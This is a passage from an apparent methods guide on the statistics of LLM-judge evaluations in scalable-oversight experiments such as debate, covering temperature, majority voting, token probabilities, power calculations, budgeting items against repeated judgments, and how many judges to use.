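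Bigger batches don't necessarily cause bigger changes. In a test reported in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the output for one prompt changed at token 58 in a batch of 8 copies, but didn't change in batches of 32 or 128. A result from one prompt doesn't establish how often such changes happen. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists LLM judging among the procedures that wrongly rely on greedy decoding being repeatable.

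Hardware also affects results. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For a small reasoning model, accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 points across the combinations. That test has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. The two models that don't write long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on AIME. Using 32-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit removed nearly all the variation, but only researchers who run the model themselves can make that change.

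Yagubyan found that two judges still gave some minority verdicts at temperature zero, and for one question the rate of minority verdicts was 50%. Position bias may explain some of this, since the trials mixed both orders of the responses. A judge that always picked the first response would have a rate of about 50% on every question, even if its output were repeatable.

Repeating a judgment at temperature zero is a useful check on the software, but a poor way to estimate how sure the judge is. The verdict changes only when numerical differences break a near-tie, so an item that receives one verdict 60% of the time at temperature 1 may receive the same verdict on every repeat at temperature zero.

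### Why a lower temperature may not reduce the error

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance, and gives an example with true-or-false questions that the model answers in one token. At temperature 1, the model's chance of answering correctly varies uniformly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The item variance is then 1/12 and the judge noise, which is the average of p(1 − p), is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance at temperature 1 was above one half, and otherwise always gets it wrong. The noise disappears, but the item variance triples to 1/4, so the total is unchanged.

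With 100 items and one verdict each, the standard error is 5 points at both temperature 0 and temperature 1. At temperature 1, averaging more verdicts per item lowers it toward 2.9 points. Extra verdicts don't lower it at temperature 0, so the researcher can only reduce it by adding items.

The variance of a single right-or-wrong verdict on a randomly drawn item is a(1 − a), where a is average accuracy. If a change of temperature doesn't affect average accuracy, the total variance stays the same, and only the shares due to judge noise and to differences between items can change.

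Setting the temperature to zero can also change accuracy. In Miller's second example, the judge's chance of answering correctly varies uniformly across questions from 1/3 to 1. The chance is below one half on a quarter of the questions, so at temperature zero the judge gets those wrong and the rest right. Its accuracy rises from 67% to 75%, and the item variance rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. A judge whose chance is below one half on most questions would lose accuracy instead.

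Temperature can also change the protocol effect that an oversight experiment measures. Suppose debate raises the judge's chance of being right from 55% to 65% on every item. The effect is 10 points at temperature 1 but zero at temperature zero, where the judge is right every time with or without debate. If debate instead raised the chance from 45% to 55%, the effect would still be 10 points at temperature 1 but would be 100 points at temperature zero. Real items differ in difficulty, which makes the distortion much smaller, but the effect measured at temperature zero still depends only on the items that debate moves across 50%.

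Miller's examples are about the variance of one score, but a lower temperature can do better when researchers compare two protocols on the same items. If debate and consultancy give the judge the same chance of a correct verdict on each item, again spread uniformly between 0 and 1, then with 100 items and one verdict per protocol at temperature 1, the difference has a standard error of 5.8 points, all from judge noise. At temperature zero, the verdicts match on every item and the difference is zero. However, if debate helps on some items and hurts on others, temperature zero exaggerates those effects. A rise from 45% to 55% in the chance of a correct verdict turns a wrong verdict into a right one, and a fall from 55% to 45% does the reverse.

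Wang measured the balance between these effects by comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about short programs. Most of the noise in the differences came from variation between repeated answers at temperature 0.8, and from which questions were in the test at 0.2. The total was similar at both settings, so lowering the temperature mostly replaced noise that repeats could reduce with noise that only more questions could reduce. Wang notes that total noise was less predictable for chain-of-thought answers, in which the model writes out its steps first, so the result may not carry over to judges that work this way.

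Temperature zero is still right when people will use the judge at temperature zero. If a developer plans to take one greedy verdict on each debate during training, the experiment should measure the accuracy of that judge. Miller makes an exception for this purpose. The larger item variance is then a real property of the judge, so the researcher has to allow for it when choosing the number of items. The temperature should always be the same under every protocol.

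### How much temperature changes real judges

The measured effect of temperature varies widely between studies. Sunkavalli took 11 of the judges that had scored essays at temperature 0.7 and used them to rescore the same essays at zero. Depending on the judge, sampling at 0.7 accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeated scores. One judge became fully deterministic at zero. The high dependability of these judges was therefore partly due to the temperature setting, and would probably have been lower at temperature 1.

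No judge's mean score changed by more than 9 points on the 1,000-point scale, far less than the differences between judges. This is only partly reassuring about the kind of shift in Miller's second example. An essay score is the sum of five ratings, so small upward and downward changes can cancel out, whereas a right-or-wrong verdict can change only by the full amount.

In Yagubyan's experiment, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Norman and colleagues did not test this effect themselves, but they cite Stureborg and colleagues (2024) and Haldar and Hockenmaier for a similar pattern, in which repeated verdicts matched more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Haldar and Hockenmaier's main runs sampled at 0.6, and the two percentages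 may not describe the same judge at both settings, so they are best read as a rough range across judges and tasks.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that temperature had almost no effect on how consistently two Qwen3 models judged pairs of answers. Each model compared the answers in both orders, and a pair counted as unstable if swapping the order did not reverse the verdict. On pairs of similar quality, as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the unstable share stayed between 0.378 and 0.379 for the smaller model and between 0.405 and 0.415 for the larger one.

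However, this score combines judge noise with position bias, and position bias probably accounts for most of it. In a separate test, Feng and colleagues had a judge repeat 800 comparisons 20 times each, and estimated that at least 97% of verdicts match the usual verdict for their pair. If that holds for the two Qwen3 models, noise in the two verdicts can explain at most about 6 points of an instability near 40. The flat scores are therefore consistent with a judge that has strong position bias and few close calls. They don't show that temperature is harmless for a judge with many close calls. Feng and colleagues also did not test temperature zero.

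Close calls may also explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Lowering the temperature from 1 hardly changes the probability of a verdict that starts at 99%, but it changes the probability of one that starts at 55% much more. Yagubyan's closely matched pairs would produce many close calls, and debate transcripts may too. A team can check this by running part of its pilot at two temperatures and comparing accuracy as well as consistency.

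### The mean, the majority vote and the token probability

If a judge reads a transcript five times and picks the right answer three times, the mean scores the item 0.6 and the majority vote scores it 1. If the judge answers in a single token, the researcher may be able to skip the repeats and read the probability of the right answer directly from the model.

The mean estimates the accuracy of the judge as it is. More repeats make the estimate more precise but do not move its expected value. A majority vote does move it. If each verdict has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that at least three of five are right is

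10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

By the same formula, a 40% chance becomes 32%. With 101 votes, a 60% chance would become about 98%. A majority vote therefore measures a different judge, one that gives its more likely verdict more often. For a one-token verdict, a majority of five has nearly the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5, as the table shows.

| Chance of a right verdict at temperature 1 | Expected mean of five | Majority of five | One verdict at temperature 0.5 | One verdict at temperature 0 |
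|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 31% | 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 69% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 94% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Voting also distorts the protocol effect. If debate raises the judge's chance of being right on an item from 60% to 70%, the accuracy of a majority vote over five judgments rises by 15 points. An increase from 80% to 90% raises it by only 5 points, because the majority was already right 94% of the time. Two teams with the same judge and the same transcripts could therefore report different effects because one averaged the judgments and the other took a majority vote.

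Yagubyan recommends majority voting with at least 10 trials. In that experiment, a single verdict matched the majority of 50 trials 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 votes. For the less stable half of the questions, even 50 votes were not enough. These numbers matter when each item needs a settled verdict, which an experiment on average accuracy doesn't require. A settled verdict can also be wrong. If a judge has a 40% chance of judging an item correctly, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

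Researchers should score the majority verdict when the real oversight system will use majority voting. For example, if a developer plans to collect five verdicts on each debate and follow the majority, the group of five is the judge, and repeating the whole vote would show how noisy its decision is. Otherwise the mean is the better main result, though a team that has saved every verdict can also report the majority.

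Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the model's random draws, can make reruns match without changing the expected accuracy. Wang calls this brittle because it works only with exactly the same model. It also doesn't remove the chance error, because the score still depends on which seed the researcher picked, and rerunning with that seed repeats the same error.

Reading the token probability instead of sampling a verdict removes the sampling noise. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, the item scores 0.6, the value that the mean of many sampled verdicts would approach. In Miller's uniform example, this cuts the variance of the overall score by two-thirds compared with one sampled verdict per item. The method takes one model call per item, but the provider has to reveal the probabilities.

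The judge may assign some probability to tokens that are not verdicts. If A has 0.57, B has 0.38 and everything else has 0.05, researchers can divide by 0.95 to get 0.60 and 0.40, or count the remainder as wrong. They should choose a rule before seeing the results. Reading the probability doesn't correct position bias, so researchers still need to run the judge on each debate in both orders.

### Judges that reason before answering

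Many LLM judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Miller's method of reading token probabilities does not work for them, because most of the randomness is in the reasoning, which usually determines the verdict before the judge states it.

Suppose that 60% of a judge's possible chains of reasoning favour the right answer and lead to the right verdict with probability 0.99, while the other 40% favour the wrong answer and lead to the right verdict with probability 0.01. A researcher who reads the probability of the right verdict at the final token after one chain will see either 0.99 or 0.01, though the judge's overall probability is about 60%. The variance of this reading is 0.23, compared with 0.24 for a plain verdict, so almost all the noise remains. Asking for the verdict before the reasoning would give a usable probability, but the judge may be less accurate without reasoning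 first.

At temperature zero, these judges pick the most likely token at each step, and the resulting chain of reasoning may lead to a different verdict from most sampled chains. A judge that is right about an item 60% of the time at temperature 1 could therefore always be wrong about it at temperature zero, which cannot happen with a one-token verdict. Small numerical differences also have more chances to change the text when the reasoning is long, as Yuan and colleagues found with their reasoning models.

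Haldar and Hockenmaier's results are consistent with this explanation. Two of their three judges are reasoning models. For the summary-checking task, the table shows the average of two accuracies for each judge, one on faithful summaries and one on unfaithful summaries.

| Judge | Single sampled run, mean ± standard deviation | Majority of three runs | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% ± 2.1 | 61.4% | 58.4% |
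| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% ± 0.5 | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 | 79.4% ± 0.3 | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Voting raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. If the judges had answered in a single token, greedy decoding (turning off sampling) should have raised it too, since it also settles on the verdict the judge is more likely to give. Instead, accuracy was slightly lower than in a single sampled run. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that greedy decoding hurts performance, but the drops are no larger than about one standard deviation between runs, so the evidence for harm is weak. The evidence is clearer that greedy decoding did not provide the gain that voting did.

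For a reasoning judge, the only remaining option is repeated sampling. Yuan and colleagues also recommend running reasoning models several times when there is enough computing power, and reporting the mean with error bars. Each repeat has to include a new chain of reasoning, because resampling only the verdict from an existing chain would mostly return the same answer.

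## Working out how many items and repeated judgments are needed

A team that has measured its judge's noise can calculate how many items it needs to detect an effect of a given size, and whether repeating judgments would cost less than adding items. Researchers in natural language processing long skipped this step. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) collected 117 comparisons based on human ratings of competing systems' output, from papers at a 2019 conference. Of these, 69% used 100 items or fewer. In their simulations, the most common design, with three raters and 100 items, had less than 80% power to detect differences below about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Automatic benchmarks had the same problem. On one with 147 test items, the minimum detectable effect was 5.3 points, while papers that claimed an improvement reported an average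 gain of 1.7 points.

### Deriving the formula

Miller derives the sample size needed to compare two models on the same questions. The same derivation applies to one judge under two protocols. It starts from the difference, on each item, between the judge's mean verdicts under debate and under consultancy. The average of these differences is the estimated protocol effect.

The variance of the true difference in the judge's chance of being right is

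variance under debate + variance under consultancy − 2 × covariance

With judge noise added, as in the pilot calculation, the variance of one per-item difference is

V = variance of the true difference + (debate noise + consultancy noise) / K

and the standard error of the effect is √(V/n).

A two-sided test at the 5% level counts the effect as significant if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is δ, 80% of estimates lie above δ − 0.84 standard errors. The design has exactly 80% power when that point coincides with the threshold for significance:

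δ − 0.84 × standard error = 1.96 × standard error

So δ must be 2.80 standard errors. Replacing the standard error with √(V/n) and solving for n gives

n = 2.80² × V / δ² = 7.85 × V / δ²

Raising power from 80% to 90% increases the multiplier from 7.85 to 10.5. Because n is inversely proportional to δ², detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many items. In one of Miller's examples, where V is 1/9, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes 969 questions. Miller therefore suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000.

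### Adding the transcripts

Miller's formula has no separate term for chance variation in what the experts wrote. With one transcript per item and protocol, this variation is part of the variance of the true difference. The extension below uses standard nested-variance algebra to separate the two and is not part of Miller's paper.

variance of the effect = (item variance + transcript variance / T + judge noise / (T × K)) / n

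Item variance is how much the protocol effect varies between items, after averaging over all the transcripts the experts might have written. Transcript variance is how much the judge's chance of being right varies between transcripts of the same item. Transcript variance and judge noise are each the sum of the values for the two protocols. Direct answering has no transcripts, so in a comparison with debate, only debate contributes to transcript variance. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, derive the same three terms for a chatbot's score on a benchmark, plus one for the choice of judges.

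Judging a transcript again reduces only the last term. Suppose that on a particular item, the honest debater finds the decisive quotation in half of all debates. The judge is right 95% of the time when the quotation is there and 45% of the time when it is missing, so its true accuracy on this item under debate is 70%. A team that generates one debate and judges it a thousand times will measure either about 95% or about 45%. The variance of this measurement is 0.063, almost all of it from whether that debate contains the quotation. Four debates with one verdict each give a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 / 4, or 0.053, so they estimate the judge's accuracy more precisely than a thousand verdicts on one debate.

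For a given number of verdicts, spreading them over more transcripts never hurts precision, but generating transcripts costs money. Whether the extra transcripts are worthwhile depends on the transcript variance, and evidence from related tasks is mixed. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) collected three sets of responses from each of three chatbots to 120 questions about office documents, and had a panel of LLM judges grade each set three times. The standard deviation of the overall score was 0.25 to 0.45 points between sets of responses, but only 0.15 to 0.18 points between gradings of the same set. They recommend spending the budget on new responses instead of regrading. However, their judges only checked whether a response contained particular facts. Each question had about 45 facts and three judges voted on each fact, so most of the judge noise averaged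 out in the score.

Zhu and colleagues found the opposite pattern. For all five models on both of their benchmarks, the variance between responses to the same prompt was smaller than the remaining variance between the judges' scores. The remaining variance includes both noise and each judge's reactions to particular conversations, so it overstates how much variance repeated judgments could remove. Neither study involved experts arguing for assigned answers, so a team that needs the transcript variance for debate will have to measure it.

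### A worked example near 80% accuracy

Take the judge from the earlier pilot, which is right about 80% of the time. Its noise variance is 0.06 per protocol, and the item and transcript variance of the difference is 0.10 in total. With one transcript per item and protocol, V is 0.10 + 0.12/K. That is 0.22 with one judgment, 0.13 with four, and 0.10 with unlimited repeats. At 5% significance and 80% power, the formula gives these numbers of items, rounded up:

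| True effect | One judgment | Four judgments | Unlimited judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 173 | 103 | 79 |
| 5 points | 691 | 409 | 314 |

For a 10-point effect, three additional judgments per transcript save 70 items. All further judgments together could save only another 24.

The number of items is often fixed, in which case rearranging the formula gives the minimum detectable effect, 2.80 × √(V/n). The middle row has as many items as each of Kenton and colleagues' tasks.

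| Items | One judgment | Four judgments | Unlimited judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 19.2 points | 14.7 points | 12.9 points |
| 128 | 11.6 points | 8.9 points | 7.8 points |
| 400 | 6.6 points | 5.1 points | 4.4 points |

No amount of rejudging would let an experiment with 47 items reliably detect a 10-point effect under these assumptions. More transcripts might. If 0.06 of the 0.10 is item variance and 0.04 is transcript variance, the number of items for a 10-point effect changes as follows:

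| Transcripts and judgments per item and protocol | V | Items |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript, judged once | 0.22 | 173 |
| One transcript, judged four times | 0.13 | 103 |
| Two transcripts, each judged twice | 0.11 | 87 |
| Four transcripts, each judged once | 0.10 | 79 |
| Unlimited transcripts | 0.06 | 48 |

The formula uses a normal approximation, which is less accurate with 47 items than with 400. For small or complicated designs, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. A team generates artificial verdicts from an assumed effect and variances, runs its planned test on them, and repeats this thousands of times. Power is the share of runs that give a significant result in the right direction.

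*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library with a power calculator. Its quick formula treats the two sets of scores as independent, so it would give a requirement of about 250 items to distinguish 75% accuracy from 85%, compared with 173 in the example. A simulation mode lets the user link the scores through shared difficulty, but Chandrahas warns that this setting is only indicative.

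### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from a 10-point effect and one transcript per item and protocol. The correlation between the judge's chances of being right under the two protocols is 0.5 in the original example. A single verdict at 80% accuracy always has a total variance of 0.16, so less judge noise means more variance between items.

| Changed assumption | Items, one judgment | Items, four judgments |
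|---|---|---|
| None | 173 | 103 |
| True effect of 5 points | 691 | 409 |
| True effect of 15 points | 77 | 46 |
| Correlation of 0 | 252 | 181 |
| Correlation of 0.8 | 126 | 55 |
| Judge noise of 0.03 per protocol | 150 | 114 |
| Judge noise of 0.09 per protocol | 197 | 91 |
| Accuracy near 65% | 246 | 146 |
| Accuracy near 90% | 98 | 58 |
| 90% power | 232 | 137 |

The effect size matters most, and the team knows least about it. The correlation matters second most. If it is zero, running the protocols on the same items is no better than running each on its own set.

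Judge noise matters less than one might expect. With four judgments per item, the noisier judge needs fewer items because averaging can remove more of its variance.

A published calculation provides a rough check on the example. With 976 items and one judgment per item, the assumed variances give a minimum detectable effect of 4.2 points. Elasky and colleagues, who ran debate and consultancy on 976 programming problems, calculated 3.3 and 4.6 points for two of their pairings of debater and judge. Their figures are not strictly comparable with the example because they used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong answers. Debate had no significant effect in either pairing. Based on their calculation, Elasky and colleagues described this as evidence against gains larger than about 3 to 5 points, not as evidence of no gain.

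### The cheapest number of judgments

Let C be the cost of everything a team pays for once per item, such as writing the question and generating a transcript under each protocol. Let c be the cost of one more judgment under both protocols. Write V as a + b/K, where a is the item and transcript variance and b is the combined judge noise. The number of items is proportional to V and each item costs C + Kc, so the total cost is proportional to

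(a + b/K) × (C + Kc) = aC + bc + acK + bC/K

Only the last two terms depend on K. One rises with K and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

K = √((b/a) × (C/c))

Suppose an item with its two transcripts costs $3 and a pair of judgments costs 10 cents. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.12, the best K is √(1.2 × 30), which is 6. For a 10-point effect, the costs are:

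| Judgments per transcript | Items | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | $536 |
| 4 | 103 | $350 |
| 6 | 95 | $342 |
| 10 | 88 | $352 |
| 20 | 84 | $420 |

The cost is nearly the same for any number of judgments per item (K) from four to ten, so the team doesn't need precise estimates of the inputs. If the judges are people and a pair of judgments costs as much as everything else for the item, the best K is √1.2, or about 1.

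A team that can also vary the number of transcripts should set K by comparing transcripts with judgments, and T by comparing items with transcripts:

K = √((judge noise / transcript variance) × (cost of a transcript / cost of a judgment))

T = √((transcript variance / item variance) × (cost of an item / cost of a transcript))

Costs again cover both protocols. If the question costs $2.40 of the $3 and the two transcripts cost the other 60 cents, and the variances split into 0.06 and 0.04 as before, K is 4.2 and T is 1.6. Two transcripts per protocol, each judged four times, would take 75 items and cost $330. That is only $12 less than the best design with one transcript, which hardly justifies the extra work.

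If items are free and only judge calls cost money, as might be the case for a team with thousands of saved transcripts, C is close to zero and one judgment per item is best. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) makes a related point about dividing a fixed number of calls between items and repeats. Noise that enters the result linearly, as in average accuracy, depends only on the total number of calls, while sampling more items also reduces the variance that comes from differences between items. Repeats have an advantage only for statistics that involve squared noise.

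Messing tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. With the same number of calls, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a design based on a pilot. When questions come from a large pool, cutting their number to a third multiplies the error by at most 1.7, so repetition alone probably doesn't explain the larger gaps. The pilot-based design also averaged over several wordings of the prompt.

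Experimental psychologists face the same choice between testing more people and giving each person more trials. *Power contours* (2019) explains that extra trials add almost no power when a single trial measures a person accurately and people differ widely, but help when the noise within a person is larger than the differences between people.

A team can also give some items more judgments than others. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that divides a fixed budget between new tasks and repeated runs, and uses disagreements between runs to calculate the confidence interval. On a coding benchmark with a budget of 1,100 outputs, the intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a method that keeps sampling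 the items whose results are still uncertain and stops early on the rest. In a planned evaluation with 200 items and 10 repeats, this saved 57% to 97% of the runs across nine settings and reached equivalent overall conclusions.

Improvised stopping rules can bias the result. Suppose a team collects two verdicts on each item and adds a third only if they disagree. If the judge has a 70% chance of being right, the expected mean verdict is 72.8%, because the third verdict is usually right and raises the average of split pairs, while matching pairs are left unchanged. Pilditch fits a statistical model to the results instead of taking a plain mean. For a small experiment, it is simpler to fix the number of verdicts per item (K) in advance, which avoids the problem.

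### Evidence that repeats help, and its limits

Wang measured how much repeated answers could improve comparisons between language models. The variance of the difference between two models' scores consists of data noise, which comes from the selection of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Across many benchmarks and over 100,000 pairs of models, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise.

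Wang illustrates the benefit with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and two models that each solve about half of them.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
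| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing removes the difficulty that the models share, and averaging removes the prediction noise. Either one alone brings only a modest improvement because it leaves the other source of error in place.

Wang's findings may not hold for oversight judges. All the data come from tests in which models answer questions themselves, and Wang notes that the findings might not apply to other kinds of evaluation. Data noise was small because the same questions tend to be hard for models of similar ability. Results from two protocols with the same judge might agree even more closely, since only the help the judge receives differs. But debate could also expose a false answer on one item and make a false answer more convincing on another, which would increase the variance between items.

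Repeating a judgment also repeats less of the process than repeating an answer does. When a language model answers a question again, the whole process is repeated. The equivalent in a debate experiment is to run a new debate and then judge it, because a second verdict on the same debate misses the variation between debates. Wang's finding also applies mainly to temperatures between 0.7 and 1, and many teams run their judges at lower temperatures.

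Judge noise can be large. In the 50 repeated scorings by Yagubyan's two judges, noise within questions made up 44.7% of the variance in scores, compared with 37.5% of the variance in single verdicts in the worked example. As with the ICCs, the similar quality of the responses probably explains part of this high share.

Wang offers a rule of thumb for teams without a pilot. On many benchmarks, the variance of a paired difference with one answer per question is about p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of the models. At 80% accuracy, V is 0.16, so detecting a 10-point effect takes 126 items. The worked example needs 173, so a team using the rule could have too few items if its protocols differ from each other more than Wang's models did.

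### What low power does to significant results

When power is low, an estimate that reaches significance is probably too large. Suppose debate truly adds 10 points, and a team runs 88 items with one judgment per transcript. The standard error is √(0.22/88), or 5 points, and the power is about 52%. An estimate has to exceed 9.8 points to be significant, so nearly all the estimates that fall below the true effect fail the test, and those that pass are mostly too high. Their average is

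true effect + standard error × φ(1.96 − true effect / standard error) / power

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Here that is 10 + 5 × 0.399 / 0.516, or 13.9 points, which overstates the true effect by 39%. (The formula leaves out the tiny chance of a significant result in the wrong direction.)

van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, give the exact version and prove that the exaggeration decreases as power increases. The result also agrees with *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016), which puts the average exaggeration at up to 1.4-fold at 50% power. At 80% power, significant results overstate the effect by only about 12%. In the earlier example with separate sets of 100 items, where power was about one in four, a true effect of 8 points would average 15 points among the significant results.

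Repeated judgments help here too. With four judgments per transcript, the experiment with 88 items would have 74% power, and its significant results would overestimate the effect by 17% on average. Confidence intervals do not solve the problem. Van Zwet and Cator also prove that when power is below about 50%, the 95% intervals around significant results contain the true effect less than 95% of the time.

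Their remedy is to shrink estimates toward zero by an amount that depends on how large real effects tend to be. If the true effects of oversight protocols had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, an estimate with a standard error of 5 points should be multiplied by 10² / (10² + 5²), or 0.8, so an estimate of 13.9 points would become 11.1. There are too few oversight experiments to determine this standard deviation with any confidence, but a reader can try several plausible values.

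Card and colleagues advise against calculating a finished experiment's power from the effect it found. An estimate that only just reaches significance always gives a power of about 50%, whatever the true effect is, so the calculation adds no information beyond the p-value.

### Estimating the inputs from a pilot

A pilot needs at least two judgments per transcript to separate judge noise from the variance between items. For each transcript, the team calculates the variance of its K verdicts, dividing by K − 1 instead of K, and then averages over the transcripts. With two judgments, this average is half the disagreement rate, or 0.06 in the earlier pilot. Dividing by K would halve this estimate to 0.03.

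The team then calculates the difference between the mean verdicts under the two protocols for each item, and the variance of these differences. Suppose the variance is 0.16 with two judgments per transcript. Noise that remains after averaging two verdicts accounts for (0.06 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.06 of this, and subtracting it leaves 0.10 for the item and transcript variance. Without the subtraction, the team would plan for 150 items with four judgments each, when 103 would be enough.

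Miller's procedure omits the subtraction because it assumes a pilot with many answers per question. With few answers, omitting it causes large errors. In Wang's test on MATH500 with five answers per question, the uncorrected estimate was off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions. Every question has the same bias, so adding questions doesn't average it out.

The team needs at least two transcripts per item to separate the item variance from the transcript variance. It calculates the variance between the mean verdicts for transcripts of the same item and again subtracts the remaining noise. In a small pilot, the resulting estimate can be negative. Researchers usually replace it with zero, but a zero estimate doesn't mean that the experts' writing has no effect. If items come in groups, such as several questions about one story, Miller recommends including whole groups in the pilot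 so that it captures the similarity within them.

These estimates are rough. Wang tested the variance formulas on simulated and real data and found typical errors of up to 25% with 100 questions and 13% with 400. The variance between items was the hardest to estimate because it tended to be the smallest. An experiment with 103 items and four judgments, planned for 80% power, has 71% power if the true V is 25% higher than the estimate and 90% if it is 25% lower. The team would need 128 items to have 80% power even in the worse case.

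A pilot is more reliable for deciding whether to add items or repeated judgments than for deciding how many to add. In Messing's simulations, the method almost always identified the change that would improve precision most, and on real data a small pilot led to the same general advice as a full run eight times larger. A team might therefore follow its pilot on which to add, but add a margin to the total number it estimates.

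It is safer to plan the main experiment around the smallest effect that would change a decision than around the pilot's estimate. A developer who would adopt debate for a gain of 5 points needs the 409 items, even if the pilot suggested a gain of 14. With 100 items and two judgments per transcript, the pilot's estimate has a standard error of 4 points, so its 95% interval is about 16 points wide. The estimate is also likely to be too high if the team goes ahead only after a significant pilot. If the team planned for 13.9 points, the average significant estimate in the example above, it would run 90 items with one judgment per transcript. The main experiment would then again have only about 52% power if the true effect is 10 points.

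## Deciding how many different judges to use

The calculations so far treat the judge as fixed, so they support claims about that judge only. A team that wants to claim that debate helps weak judges in general has to test several of them.

### Adding judges to the error

Suppose a team could measure the protocol effect exactly for every judge in some class. Debate might add 12 points for one model, 6 for another and 1 for a third. The variance of these true effects is the judge-by-protocol variance. If J judges each read the same transcripts once, then

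variance of the effect = judge-by-protocol variance / J + (item and transcript variance + judge noise / J) / n

The first term does not contain n, so adding items does not reduce it. If the true effect varies between judges with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error with three judges is at least 5/√3, or 2.9 points, however many items are used. The standard errors in the table, given in points, also include the variances from the earlier worked example (0.10 for items and transcripts, 0.12 for noise). The calculation assumes that debate helps most on the same items for every judge. If those items differ between judges, extra judges help slightly more.

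| Judges | 100 items | 400 items | Unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

With 100 items, using three judges who each give one verdict per transcript produces a standard error of 4.7 points. Using one judge who gives three verdicts per transcript costs about the same, but the standard error is 6.2 points for a claim about the whole class of judges and 3.7 points for a claim about that judge alone.

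These numbers understate the uncertainty with small panels, because the team also has to estimate the spread between judges from the same few judges. The multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 2.26 with ten judges, 2.78 with five and 4.30 with three. With unlimited items, the interval would be ±3.6 points with ten judges, ±6.2 with five and ±12.4 with three. Detecting an average effect of 5 points with 80% power would take ten judges.

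The 5 points are a plausible assumption. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a protocol in which the two experts work through their disagreement together. The new protocol's advantage over debate was 6.3 points with the weakest of three judge tiers, and −3.7 and −2.8 points with the stronger two. These three numbers average almost zero, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. The true standard deviation may be smaller, because some of that spread is sampling error and the comparison leaves out a second pair of experts for which the judges showed no significant variation in ability.

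### Chosen judges and sampled judges

A developer that will only ever use two particular models as judges can treat them as fixed, report the effect for each one, and leave out the judge-by-protocol variance. The remaining error comes from items, transcripts and noise. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark scored by LLMs, takes this approach with five judges and publishes a correction for the leniency of each. With that correction, any one of the five can score a new model and place it within about three ranks of where all five together would.

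If the judges stand for a class, such as models much weaker than the experts, the analysis has to include the variance between judges. Nobody can draw LLM judges at random from a list, so the sample is always a convenience sample. The team should at least say which class it has in mind and choose models that span it. If the effect clearly depends on a known property such as capability, the trend is more informative than an average over whichever models were in the panel.

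With three or four judges, a team can hardly estimate how much judges vary, so it is usually better to report each judge's results separately. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), a paired experiment with 43 comparisons, reports the effect for each judge and then recalculates the result with each judge left out in turn. It advises readers to look at the direction and size of each judge's effect instead of the p-values alone, because 43 comparisons give little statistical power for any single judge. Leaving out judges shows whether the result depends on one of them, but not what a judge outside the panel would have done.

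### Generalizability theory

Besides judges and items, a team samples the wording of the judge's instructions, choosing one out of many. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological and educational tests, handles all these sources of variation at once and involves two calculations.

The first, called a G-study, uses a pilot in which every judge assesses every item under every wording, with repeats. A statistical model then splits the variance into a part for each source and each combination of sources, such as judges reacting differently to particular items. The second, called a D-study, predicts the error of designs that nobody has run yet. It divides each variance by the number of things the new design would average over: the judge variance by the number of judges, the wording variance by the number of wordings, and the noise by the total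 number of verdicts.

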